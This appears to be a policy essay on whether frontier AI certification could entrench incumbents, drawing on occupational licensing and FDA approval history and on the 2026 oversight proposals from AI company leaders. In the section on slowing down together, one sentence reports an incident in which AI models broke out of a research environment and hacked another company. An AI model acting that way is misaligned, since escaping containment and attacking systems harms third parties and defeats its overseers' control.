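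Barrios finds that the rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. In Leland's model, a minimum standard removes the worst sellers. But an extra year of study mainly removes people who can't spare the time or have a better use for it, so this kind of requirement can shrink a profession without raising its quality.

Loosening a requirement can have the opposite effect. Acevedo Rebolledo, Blanchard and Cellini (2025) studied US states that cut the training hours for cosmetologists, who style hair and care for skin and nails. According to Nova SBE Public Policy Institute's *The Impact of Reducing Licensing Hours*, the number of people completing the training more than doubled and tuition fell by about 14 percent. The researchers found no sign of worse service, but they had to judge quality by indirect measures such as wages, which also depend on the number of cosmetologists.

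Customer ratings are more direct, and they aren't evidence for licensing either. *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026) covered 38 occupations in a sample of 15 million American business establishments. Stricter requirements generally weren't associated with better ratings, and in some cases they were associated with worse ones. However, customers can judge whether an electrician got the lights working and charged a fair price, but usually not whether the wiring will start a fire in ten years.

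Vaheesan and Pasquale argue more broadly in *The Politics of Professionalism* that the case against licensing has little empirical support, because studies of its effect on wages rarely include a convincing analysis of what the training is worth. Kleiner and Soltas answer part of this by estimating what customers will pay for the training, and the midwife study answers another part by counting deaths. Miron claims that the existing evidence doesn't support the quality argument for licensing. That claim is too strong if it includes midwives, but it fits most of the research on florists, tour guides and accountants.

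Licensing boards also decide who has to leave a profession, and many are lenient. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* describes a later book in which Allensworth found that boards let bad doctors and lawyers keep practising after disciplinary hearings. Some of them can no longer work for the best hospitals and firms, and end up treating or representing people who are poor or in prison. Allensworth still favours licences for dangerous work that requires professional judgment. A board that is strict with applicants but lenient with existing practitioners does more to protect practitioners' incomes than to protect the public. A useful test of an AI certifier would be to compare how often it refuses certificates with how often it withdraws them.

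### What carries over to AI

Because a profession has thousands of members, one more lawyer barely reduces the others' income. In the Cournot example, a thousand sellers would each lose about 0.2 percent of their profit to one more, while three AI companies would each lose 36 percent to a fourth. Lawyers therefore have little reason to care about any particular applicant, and they need an association to act against applicants in general. Each AI company has much more at stake, and the companies could coordinate in a single meeting. They would find it harder to hide what they were doing, though, because a new rule that happened to exclude one well-known company would attract lawyers and journalists, while a pass mark that fails a few hundred more graduates looks routine.

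The evidence about who sits on licensing boards applies better to AI, because AI certifiers will also depend on people from the industry they assess. North Carolina's dentists could restrict competition without conspiring or believing they were doing wrong, because competitors made the decisions and nobody outside the profession had to approve them. Antitrust law could restrain an AI standards body in a similar position.

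Occupational licences usually last for a career, subject to renewal, so a lawyer who votes to raise the bar exam's pass mark never has to take the harder exam. How bar examiners behave is therefore a fair guide to how AI companies would behave if one permanent certificate covered the whole company, but a poor guide if each model needed its own. Grandfathering, such as exempting models based on an already approved one, would make per-model certification more like occupational licensing.

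AI certification could also be better than occupational licensing at telling good work from bad, because a certifier can run thousands of tests on the same model that will be sold. A licensing board can't observe an accountant's future work, so it requires more years of study in the hope that this helps. Certification loses its advantage if the rules focus on the company instead of the model, for example by requiring a minimum number of safety staff or several years of experience. Like the 150-hour rule, such requirements would keep out small, careful developers along with careless ones.

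Of the licensing findings, the estimates of overall loss apply least well to AI certification. Kleiner and Soltas measure the benefit of licensing by what customers will pay for it, and they deliberately leave out harm to anyone else. They give the example of a construction site, where an accident can injure passersby. Much of the case for certifying frontier models concerns harm to people who, like those passersby, are not customers.

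Self-interested safety arguments are also harder to expose when the harm falls on third parties. The Federal Trade Commission could reject the North Carolina board's safety argument because it had what it called "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists was safe. Non-dentists had been whitening teeth for years, and their customers could report the results. No such record exists when an incumbent warns that a rival's unreleased model could help someone attack a hospital.

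## What drug approval shows about fees, delays and rivals

A company must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each new drug it wants to sell in the United States, so each approval serves as both a safety certificate and a licence. Drug companies compete with one another's new drugs and with generics, which are cheap copies that usually appear when an older drug's patents expire. The companies have paid the FDA fees to review new drugs faster, and some have worked hard to slow its approval of generics.

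### The 1962 efficacy rule

In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous antifreeze ingredient killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. The FDA had only 60 days to block a drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for frontier AI. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress gave the FDA 180 days and required companies to prove in clinical trials that new drugs worked.

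The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He blamed the 1962 rule for the drop and estimated that it cost patients, on net, as much as a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

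Peltzman also looked for benefits. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing useless drugs before 1962, they would have abandoned them with experience, and he found little sign of this. However, many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can credit a useless drug for years. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third. Many of these were new combinations or versions of old ingredients, so the count doesn't directly offset the drugs Peltzman considered lost, but it suggests that doctors' experience was a poor test of whether a drug worked.

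Defenders of the rule also argue that it made the remaining drugs more valuable, because a doctor who trusts that every approved drug works will prescribe a new one more readily. A company's profit from that trust isn't a scarcity rent, because the company would still earn it if regulators approved more good drugs. The effect is hard to measure, since every new drug after 1962 came with the same assurance.

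The rule affected large and small companies very differently. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used trends in Britain to estimate how productive American drug research would have been without FDA regulation. Smaller American companies suffered what he calls devastating reductions in research productivity. The largest lost little, and the sales they gained from weaker competition apparently more than covered the loss. Hviid and Olczak's theory of fixed costs would predict this, because a trial costs a small company about as much as a large one.

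The gain doesn't show that large companies wanted the efficacy requirement. Upjohn, a large manufacturer, went to court to keep selling Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, after the FDA found no adequate proof that it worked. Upjohn lost in 1970. Congress had applied the requirement to drugs approved since 1938 as well as to new ones, so it threatened existing products. If Congress had grandfathered those products, large companies would have had much less reason to fight the requirement.

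### Why experienced companies wait less

Small companies may also wait longer for the FDA's decision. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies. One of them, by the political economist Mary Olson, covered 1990 to 1992 and found faster approval for larger companies and for those that had submitted more drugs. This could be a sign of capture, but Olson also found that foreign companies, which can't contribute directly to American political campaigns, got faster approval than American ones.

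Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested the capture explanation on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that the FDA never approved. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved over 40 percent of the applications from companies in the largest sales category, but only 15 percent of those from small companies. The researchers measured companies' political influence by their lobbying, age and nationality, and found no consistent sign that it mattered. Up to 70 percent of the large companies' advantage arose because the FDA knew them better and because they were more often the first to submit a drug for a given disease. Familiarity alone accounted for 30 to 55 percent.

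Carpenter explained both causes with a mathematical model. In *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004), a regulator learns how dangerous a drug is by watching how much harm it does in trials. The harm observed by time *t* is:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random variation and σ is the size of that variation. A longer review gives a better estimate of μ, but it keeps patients waiting, and they may complain to politicians. The regulator approves the drug once the benefit of approval exceeds the expected damage to its own reputation plus the value of waiting for more evidence.

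A simplified example shows why familiarity helps. Suppose the regulator must reach a certainty of 1 about how dangerous a promising drug is before approving it, and each month of review adds 1/12. The regulator starts at 0.5 for a familiar company's drug but at 0.25 for a newcomer's, because it knows little about how carefully the newcomer works. The familiar company gets approval after six months and the newcomer after nine, even if the drugs are identical and the regulator applies the same standard to both. In Carpenter's full model, a familiar company can keep this advantage even with a safety record somewhat worse than the industry average.

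Being first also helps because patients with no treatment press hard for one, and much of that pressure disappears once they have it. The FDA then has less reason to hurry with the next drug, even if it is better. After the FDA approved the AIDS drug AZT in 1987, political pressure for AIDS treatments waned. Later drugs that were arguably superior took longer to win approval, at least until 1992.

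Carpenter's model is a problem for Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains, because a regulator with no ties to industry can produce the same pattern of gains as a captured one. An AI certifier that had already tested five of an incumbent's models would probably also take longer to test a newcomer's first model.

The evidence on company size is less settled than these results suggest. According to Forrest and colleagues, Carpenter's published studies found that company characteristics had little or no influence on approval times, which conflicts with the 2004 working paper. Olson found that large companies' advantage shrank after the FDA began charging fees in 1992, while the working paper found it almost unchanged. More than half of the 15 studies come from Carpenter's and Olson's research programmes, so there is little independent evidence to resolve these disagreements.

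The working paper also had to use lobbying figures from the late 1990s for the whole period. It covered only drugs that companies submitted for approval, so it left out any small company that gave up during clinical trials. Those trials have traditionally taken more than half of a drug's time to market, so the figures on review times could understate the full disadvantage of being small.

### Companies that paid for more reviewers

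In 1987, the median approval time for a new drug was 29 months, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an emergency physicians' guide to the approval process. Taxpayers funded all the reviews. Drug companies had opposed earlier proposals for user fees, since a fee without faster reviews would have been just another tax. They accepted fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 in return for review deadlines and an assurance that the money would add to the FDA's budget instead of replacing it.

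The fee a company paid per application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months for drugs approved between a further reform in 2012 and the end of 2022. The average number of approvals rose from 23 to 45 a year.

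The fees account for only part of the improvement. Between the same two periods, the share of new drugs that benefited from a special designation or faster approval route rose from 49 to 74 percent. Some of these routes also accept weaker evidence, such as a change in a blood test result instead of longer survival.

Researchers also disagree about how the fees worked. In a 2003 study, Carpenter's team estimated that every 100 additional FDA staff shortened approval by 3.3 months, whether companies or taxpayers funded them. Olson estimated in 2004 that the fee system cut average review time by 34 percent even after accounting for the additional resources. If Olson is right, the fees paid for more staff, but the deadlines or the FDA's new dependence on industry money also changed how the agency behaved.

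The fees that established companies paid also helped their rivals. Established companies accepted this because their own next drugs had to go through the same queue. The 2003 study found no evidence that larger or more politically active companies gained more from the fees than others.

Faster reviews may have reduced drug safety. The law set a target of deciding 90 percent of applications on time, and many approvals then came just before the deadline. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and two medical researchers found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were two to three times more likely to be recalled for safety reasons than drugs approved earlier or later. They were also two to seven times more likely to need a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest. In a 2012 study covering a longer period, Carpenter's team again found more safety problems with drugs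 approved close to the deadline.

These studies compare drugs approved at different points in the review, so they don't show that faster reviews in general are dangerous. The drugs that took reviewers the full time may also have been the most difficult ones, which would have caused more trouble anyway. Carpenter suggested relying less on deadlines and more on "stable growth in FDA resources" (Harvard News Office, 2008).

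Under priority review, the FDA aims to decide within six months. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a finding that drugs with priority review were twice as likely to need later changes to their labels, which list risks and approved uses. But it also cites a median health gain per patient equal to about 64 days in full health, compared with fewer than three days for drugs with standard review. Speed didn't cause this gain, since the FDA reserves most priority reviews for drugs that promise a large improvement. Because the gain was larger, though, delaying these drugs would have harmed patients much more than delaying drugs with standard review.

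### What four months are worth

The market for priority review vouchers puts a price on a faster review. Congress created the vouchers to reward companies that develop treatments for neglected tropical diseases, and later extended them to drugs for rare childhood diseases and some emergency threats. A voucher gives a company a six-month review for another drug that would otherwise get the standard ten months. The company can also sell the voucher.

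| Seller | Date of sale | Price | Price per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zevra | 2025 | $150 million | $37.5 million |
| Bavarian Nordic | 2025 | $160 million | $40 million |
| Jazz | 2025 | $200 million | $50 million |
| Fortress | February 2026 | $205 million | $51 million |
| Rocket | April 2026 | $180 million | $45 million |
| Denali | June 2026 | $195 million | $49 million |
| Egetis | November 2026 | $190 million | $47.5 million |

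Most of these prices come from Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*. BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M* gives the date of Jazz's sale. RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M* covers Denali's sale, and Egetis Therapeutics announced its own.

The prices partly reflect how scarce the vouchers are. Vouchers used to sell for around $100 million, Fierce Pharma reports, but prices rose after the programme for rare childhood diseases lapsed in December 2024 and companies feared it would not return. Congress has since extended the programme to September 2029, but BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) found that the going rate stayed above $150 million.

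A buyer who pays $190 million expects to gain at least that much, but most drugs could not earn it back in four months. The price therefore reflects what speed is worth for the most profitable drugs, not the average one. Some of that value may come from a rival's delay. When Knight Therapeutics was selling a voucher in 2014, its chief executive suggested that companies leading a race might buy it because they "don't want their competitor to hop on a faster bus", according to RAPS's *Gilead makes record setting purchase*. Gilead bought that voucher for $125 million.

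Hiring reviewers would save time much more cheaply than vouchers do. If 100 more staff cost $30 million a year (an assumption) and the FDA approved 45 drugs, the cost would be about $0.7 million per drug. The 2003 estimate of 3.3 months saved dates from a period of much longer reviews, but even if the additional staff now saved only a tenth of that, each month saved would cost about $2 million per drug, compared with $47.5 million for the Egetis voucher. But the additional staff would speed up every company's drugs, while a voucher moves its buyer ahead of the others, so a company could reasonably support higher fees for everyone and still pay far more for a voucher.

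The FDA introduced another kind of voucher in 2025, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, for drugs that serve "national health priorities". The agency promised holders a decision within one to two months, and companies couldn't sell the voucher. Barrie (2026) reports in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* that experts consistently questioned how the agency awarded these vouchers. The ordinary vouchers go to any company that develops a qualifying drug, which leaves officials less room to favour particular companies.

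### How brand-name companies held back generics

Since 1984, a generic drug maker hasn't needed to repeat the original clinical trials. It can rely on the original company's evidence if it shows that its copy delivers the same ingredient to the body in the same way. To make that comparison, it needs samples of the original drug.

Generic makers can usually buy samples of a brand-name drug from a wholesaler. But the FDA restricts the distribution of some dangerous drugs, and several brand-name companies cited these restrictions when they refused to sell samples. In 2014, the generic maker Mylan sued Celgene, alleging that it had used safety rules in this way to keep out a competitor to two of its drugs. One was thalidomide, the drug that had led to the 1962 law, which Celgene was selling as a treatment for other diseases under strict controls to prevent birth defects.

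The CREATES Act of 2019 lets a generic maker sue for samples if the original company won't sell them on reasonable commercial terms. If the FDA restricts the drug's distribution, the generic maker must first get the agency's authorisation, which depends on the maker's plans for handling the drug safely. The restriction stays in place, but the FDA decides whether the generic maker meets it, rather than the company that would lose sales.

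Brand-name companies also petitioned the FDA late in a generic's review, asking the agency to require more tests or reject the generic. Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, studied petitions from 2011 to 2015 that could have delayed a generic. Brand-name companies filed most of them, and the FDA denied 92 percent.

A petition with little chance of success can still be worth filing. Suppose a drug earns $2 million a day in profit and a generic would take nearly all of it. Delaying the generic by a month is worth about $60 million, so a petition that costs $500,000 is worth filing if it has even a 1 percent chance of causing that delay. Some petitions did raise valid concerns, and the FDA can't ignore those just because the petitioner benefits. In 2007 Congress instead told the agency not to delay a generic because of a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public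 health, and later gave it 150 days to respond.

A shortage of reviewers delayed generics too. By October 2012, more than 2,800 generic applications were waiting, and a typical review took about two and a half years. The 1992 fees had paid for reviews of new drugs, while separate staff handled generics. A brand-name company could therefore get quicker decisions on its new drugs while generic copies of its old ones waited.

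Under the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of 2012, generic drug makers agreed to pay the FDA about $300 million a year to hire more staff, and the FDA took on targets for reviewing applications faster and clearing its backlog. The companies knew that this would also increase competition among generics. But the largest of them had many applications waiting, which gave them the same reason to pay that brand-name companies had in 1992.

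The fees were meant to let more generics onto the market, but they were harder on small makers and could push them out. Each American plant that made finished generics paid about $175,000 in the first year, regardless of sales. That came to about $3,500 per product for a plant with 50 products, while a plant with only one had to cover the whole fee from that product.

In 2017, Congress changed generic drug fees so that a company with no more than five approved generics paid a tenth of the full annual company fee, and owners owed no fee on a plant until it was part of an approved application. More generics entered the market in the following years, and prices fell. The FDA was also taking other steps to speed up generics, so the new fees can't be credited with all of this.

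### How approval made an old gout drug expensive

Colchicine, a gout drug, was on the market long before the United States required drugs to be approved. Several companies sold it for pennies a pill without ever applying for approval. In 2006, the FDA began the Unapproved Drugs Initiative, which aimed to get such old drugs either approved or off the market.

URL Pharma applied for FDA approval of colchicine. It tested the drug in a one-week trial with 185 patients, according to RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took a Huge Toll on CMS* (2020), and also studied how it interacted with other drugs. The research showed that a lower dose than doctors often prescribed worked about as well and caused fewer side effects. In 2009, the FDA approved the company's version, Colcrys, and granted it three years of exclusive marketing rights for acute gout and seven years for familial Mediterranean fever,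 a rare inherited disease.

Cohen (2010), in *The Law of Unintended Consequences Rears Its Head*, writes that the company then asked a California court for a preliminary injunction against other makers of colchicine. The court refused and moved the case to New Jersey. But in autumn 2010 the FDA removed the unapproved versions from the market.

In *Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years*, Ly, Giuriato and Song (2023) followed Americans with gout who had insurance through an employer. The average price of a colchicine prescription rose about 17-fold, from $11.25 in 2009 to $190.49 in 2011. Patients' share rose from about $7 to $39.

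Patients' gout seems to have become harder to control after the removal. Ly and colleagues found that patients took 27 percent fewer colchicine pills in the years after it than before, adjusting for changes in the patients' characteristics. Emergency visits for gout rose by 40 percent. The study had no control group, so something else may have contributed. Use of allopurinol, which helps prevent attacks, rose by 32 percent and probably prevented some of the harm.

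URL Pharma said the price reflected the high cost of testing, research and educating doctors, according to HCPLive's *Treating Painful Gout Recently Became Much More Expensive*. No other company selling the drug as a single-ingredient product had applied for approval. Without exclusive rights, a company that paid for a trial would have had to compete immediately with others that hadn't, so some reward was probably necessary. But the reward didn't depend on the size of the investment. A one-week trial earned the same three years of exclusive rights as a much larger one would have.

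Colchicine shows how much a certified company can gain when regulators ban uncertified products that have the same active ingredient and sell for a small fraction of its own product's price.

Several legal protections kept the price high, and only some of them came from the approval system.

| Protection | What it stopped | When it ended or ends |
|---|---|---|
| FDA removal of unapproved versions | Sale of the old, cheap pills | When a maker gets its own approval |
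| Exclusive rights for gout | Approval of competing versions for acute gout | 2012 |
| Exclusive rights for familial Mediterranean fever | Approval of competing versions for that disease | 2016 |
| Patents | Sale of generics without a licence or a successful legal challenge | 2029 |

*Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs* describes the FDA's review as leading to exclusive patent rights, but the FDA grants exclusive marketing rights, while the patent office grants patents. Until 2012, the removal and the exclusive rights were enough to explain the high price. After that, patents accounted for more of it. Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020) quotes a researcher as saying that more than six independent generics had FDA approval by then, but that the generics on sale were "authorized" ones, which are sold with the brand owner's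 permission. Faster FDA review would have made little difference at that stage.

Colchicine was an extreme case. Gupta, Dhruva, Fox and Ross (2017), in *The FDA Unapproved Drugs Initiative*, studied 34 drugs that went through the same process between 2006 and 2015. Among the 26 with available prices, the median increase was 37 percent over the two years before and after the FDA acted or approved a version. The number of drugs in shortage rose from 17 to 25. Nearly 90 percent of the drugs that gained an approved version did so through published literature or equivalence tests, without a new clinical trial. Patients therefore often paid more without getting much new evidence, although approval let the FDA check the drugs' manufacturing and labels.

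### Which queue a company has to join

Brand-name drug companies have generally supported more capacity to review their new drugs and often resisted quick approval of generic copies of their existing ones. They could do both because new drugs and generics went through separate queues. If the same reviewers had handled both in order of arrival, a company that wanted its new cancer drug approved quickly would have had to accept faster approval of generics as well.

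There are exceptions. A company that is ahead of its rivals may prefer a slow queue even for new drugs, as Knight's sales pitch suggests. Generic makers don't always welcome other generics, because the first to challenge a patent can earn 180 days without competition from most of the others. Companies accepted fees in 1992 only with guarantees of faster service, so a company with products in the queue won't necessarily support every plan to fund the regulator.

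Drug companies' motive for resisting generics also came mostly from patents. While a patent lasts, a company can charge far more than its costs, and it loses most of that income when generics arrive. Each month of delay is therefore very valuable, even if the delay comes from a missing sample or a late petition. AI companies have patents too, but these don't usually stop a rival from building a model that does the same job, so an AI company would normally have less to gain from delaying a rival than a drug company has from delaying a generic.

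The closest parallel in AI would be a cheaper model that reproduces most of what an incumbent's older model can do. If certifiers reviewed such models separately from new frontier models, incumbents could support a generous budget for frontier reviews and let the queue for cheaper models grow. They could also insist that a cheaper model repeat every test, as generic makers once had to repeat clinical trials. Repeating the tests could be justified if the copy lacked the original's safeguards, which can't happen in the same way with a chemically identical pill.

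## What AI companies have asked governments to do

AI companies began asking for rules in 2023, before any of them needed approval to release a model in the United States. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a licensing system that year, and in 2025 OpenAI sought relief from state laws. By mid-2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published plans for outside bodies that could restrict a dangerous model.

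### From licensing to lighter rules

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. He also favoured independent audits and asked the senators not to hold back small companies and open-source developers. OpenAI would have needed licences too, but it had released GPT-4, then the leading model, two months earlier, so it had the most to gain if the agency was slow to license new models.

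*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several other licensing proposals from this period, including one from Microsoft. It defines approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to veto the product. Approval regulation works for drugs partly because the regulator can identify the product, knows which harms to look for and can see who is developing what. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions. They also suggest that approval may depend partly on an industry having few companies, since a regulator can't keep track of thousands. If so, a licensing agency would have its own reason to prefer few developers, even if no company lobbied for that.

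By 2025, OpenAI was asking for nearly the opposite. In a March submission on the White House's AI plans, it offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. Google's submission also asked for federal law to override the states' differing rules on frontier models. In May, Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

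Most of these requests are for lighter rules, which help newcomers as well as incumbents, so they don't fit an attempt to profit from scarce licences. The exception is OpenAI's recommendation that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese-made models that create privacy and security risks. OpenAI also described DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap downloadable models, as state-controlled. In the earlier Cournot example, certified companies gained more from a ban on cheap uncertified models than from blocking the next applicant. The privacy argument is reasonable for DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China, but much weaker for a copy of the model that an American company runs on its own computers.

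For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture by the AI industry.

| Channel of influence | Experts who raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
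| Officials' deference to high-status companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mainly worried that companies would obtain weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. These fears match the 2025 requests better than Altman's 2023 call for licences. The counts show only how many experts mentioned each channel, not how well it worked. The interviews also took place before the 2026 proposals.

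### Three plans for outside approval

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the first detailed plan of the year. Anthropic had until then mainly supported disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. Amodei wrote that the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release or reverse one already made.

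Altman's plan appeared in the Financial Times. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The forum would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Certifying countries creates a risk that the other two plans avoid. If a careful developer couldn't get a certificate because its government had stayed out of the forum, anything its certified rivals earned from the developer's absence would be scarcity rent.

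On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | Amodei, June 2026 | Altman, mid-2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 |
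|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Federal agency, or several private bodies it authorises | US-led international forum | One industry-funded body under federal oversight |
| What it assesses | Models above a computing threshold | Countries and companies | Models that reach set benchmark scores |
| Compulsory? | From the start | Compliance as a condition of access to models and markets | After a voluntary phase |

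Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

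Hassabis doesn't say what would happen if a compulsory review took longer than 30 days. A rule like the 1938 drug law, which let a company sell unless the FDA objected in time, would prevent a queue but might let an untested model through. If developers had to wait until a model passed, 30 days would be only a target.

The exemption also depends on whether the qualifying score rises as AI improves. Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks, but he leaves this detail open. If the score rises each year, a newcomer whose model matches last year's best could sell it without review, which would help competition. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better one appears. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said that open-source models could have such capabilities within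 18 months. To catch those models, the body would have to keep some thresholds fixed, and more newcomers would then cross them every year.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. This would be a clear improvement on North Carolina's dental board, where practising dentists held the majority. The developers would still have some influence, because they would provide most of the funding and the body would consult them on its first tests. Hassabis expects the body to develop its own secret tests later and to encourage outside auditors to help.

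FINRA has a mixed reputation. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports criticism from Senator Elizabeth Warren and from a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said that some large brokerages find its fines cheaper than complying. A consulting firm identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk firms, but FINRA applied the label to none in the first year. These complaints are about leniency towards existing members and don't show that FINRA keeps newcomers out. A certifier that is lenient with everyone creates little scarcity but also little safety.

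The plan was popular with the companies it would cover. Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a precise timetable for making the system compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

### A proposal to slow down together

In September, Amodei called for slower AI progress. He cited AI's growing role in building its own successors and a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally,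 democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI followed within a day, according to Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026).

The second step is legally difficult because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Erickson quotes Amodei as writing that it would be "helpful for the U.S. government to mediate or at least enable these discussions". An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, but is also the kind of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

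The Cournot example illustrates those concerns. Three certified companies earn 506.25 each, but they would earn 675 each if they could agree to restrict their combined output to what a monopolist would sell. This gain of 168.75 is nearly as large as the 182.25 that each would lose if a fourth company entered.

Amodei proposes to limit the growth of capabilities, not sales or prices, but companies could still profit from such a limit. Zhang and colleagues found that a version's share of revenue halves in 12 weeks. If all the companies agreed to release versions half as often, and the halving time then rose to 24 weeks, each version would earn about twice as much over its lifetime in a market of constant size. The companies would have roughly the same total revenue while developing half as many models. Customers would lose because AI would get cheaper more slowly.

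The same agreement could benefit society if the extra time went into making models safer. No company can safely slow down alone if its customers will switch to a faster rival, so even a sincere proposal would have to involve competitors. The agreement's details matter more than its existence. Companies could share safety findings and wait for evaluators to finish their work without discussing prices, customers or which products to launch. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), however, calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

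### The charge of cartel and capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, has been the best-known critic of Anthropic's proposals. While he was President Trump's "AI czar", he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, October 2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

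Sacks later made the charge more specific. In March 2026 he said Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell advanced chips. In August he argued that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him predicting "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". After the September essay, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also disputed METR's independence, saying it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

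Combined with some of Erickson's points, this is a serious argument. Anthropic already has the lawyers, security staff and government contacts that certification would require. A threshold based on model size would apply to each challenger just as it became a real competitor. By Erickson's figure, the best open models are only about four months behind the closed ones, so Anthropic will lose its advantage unless the government slows the open models down. An evaluator close to Anthropic would have a say in who passes. If the leading companies were allowed to discuss the pace of development, they could agree not to compete too hard. The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying about the dangers, because people can easily come to believe in a danger when the remedy is profitable.

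Erickson adds that large companies easily absorb the fixed cost of audits, but liability for harm grows with the use of a company's products and would cost Anthropic more. He says the September essay doesn't mention product liability.

Amodei replied to the general charge in August. He said that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing. He wanted rules that would "leave room" for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

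The exemptions address much of the cost argument, because a start-up below Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold pays nothing. Assuming an audit costs $5 million a year, it would take 1 percent of revenue from a company at the threshold and less than 0.01 percent from Anthropic, at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026. The smaller company is at a real disadvantage, but 1 percent of revenue is unlikely to decide whether it can compete.

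The exemptions don't address Sacks's point about queues. A company that has just crossed the threshold and has only one product to sell will suffer more from a six-month wait than from the price of an audit. His point about METR also deserves an answer, whatever the truth about its connections. If companies choose their own evaluators, the public has to trust their choice. A government could remove that problem by assigning evaluators itself.

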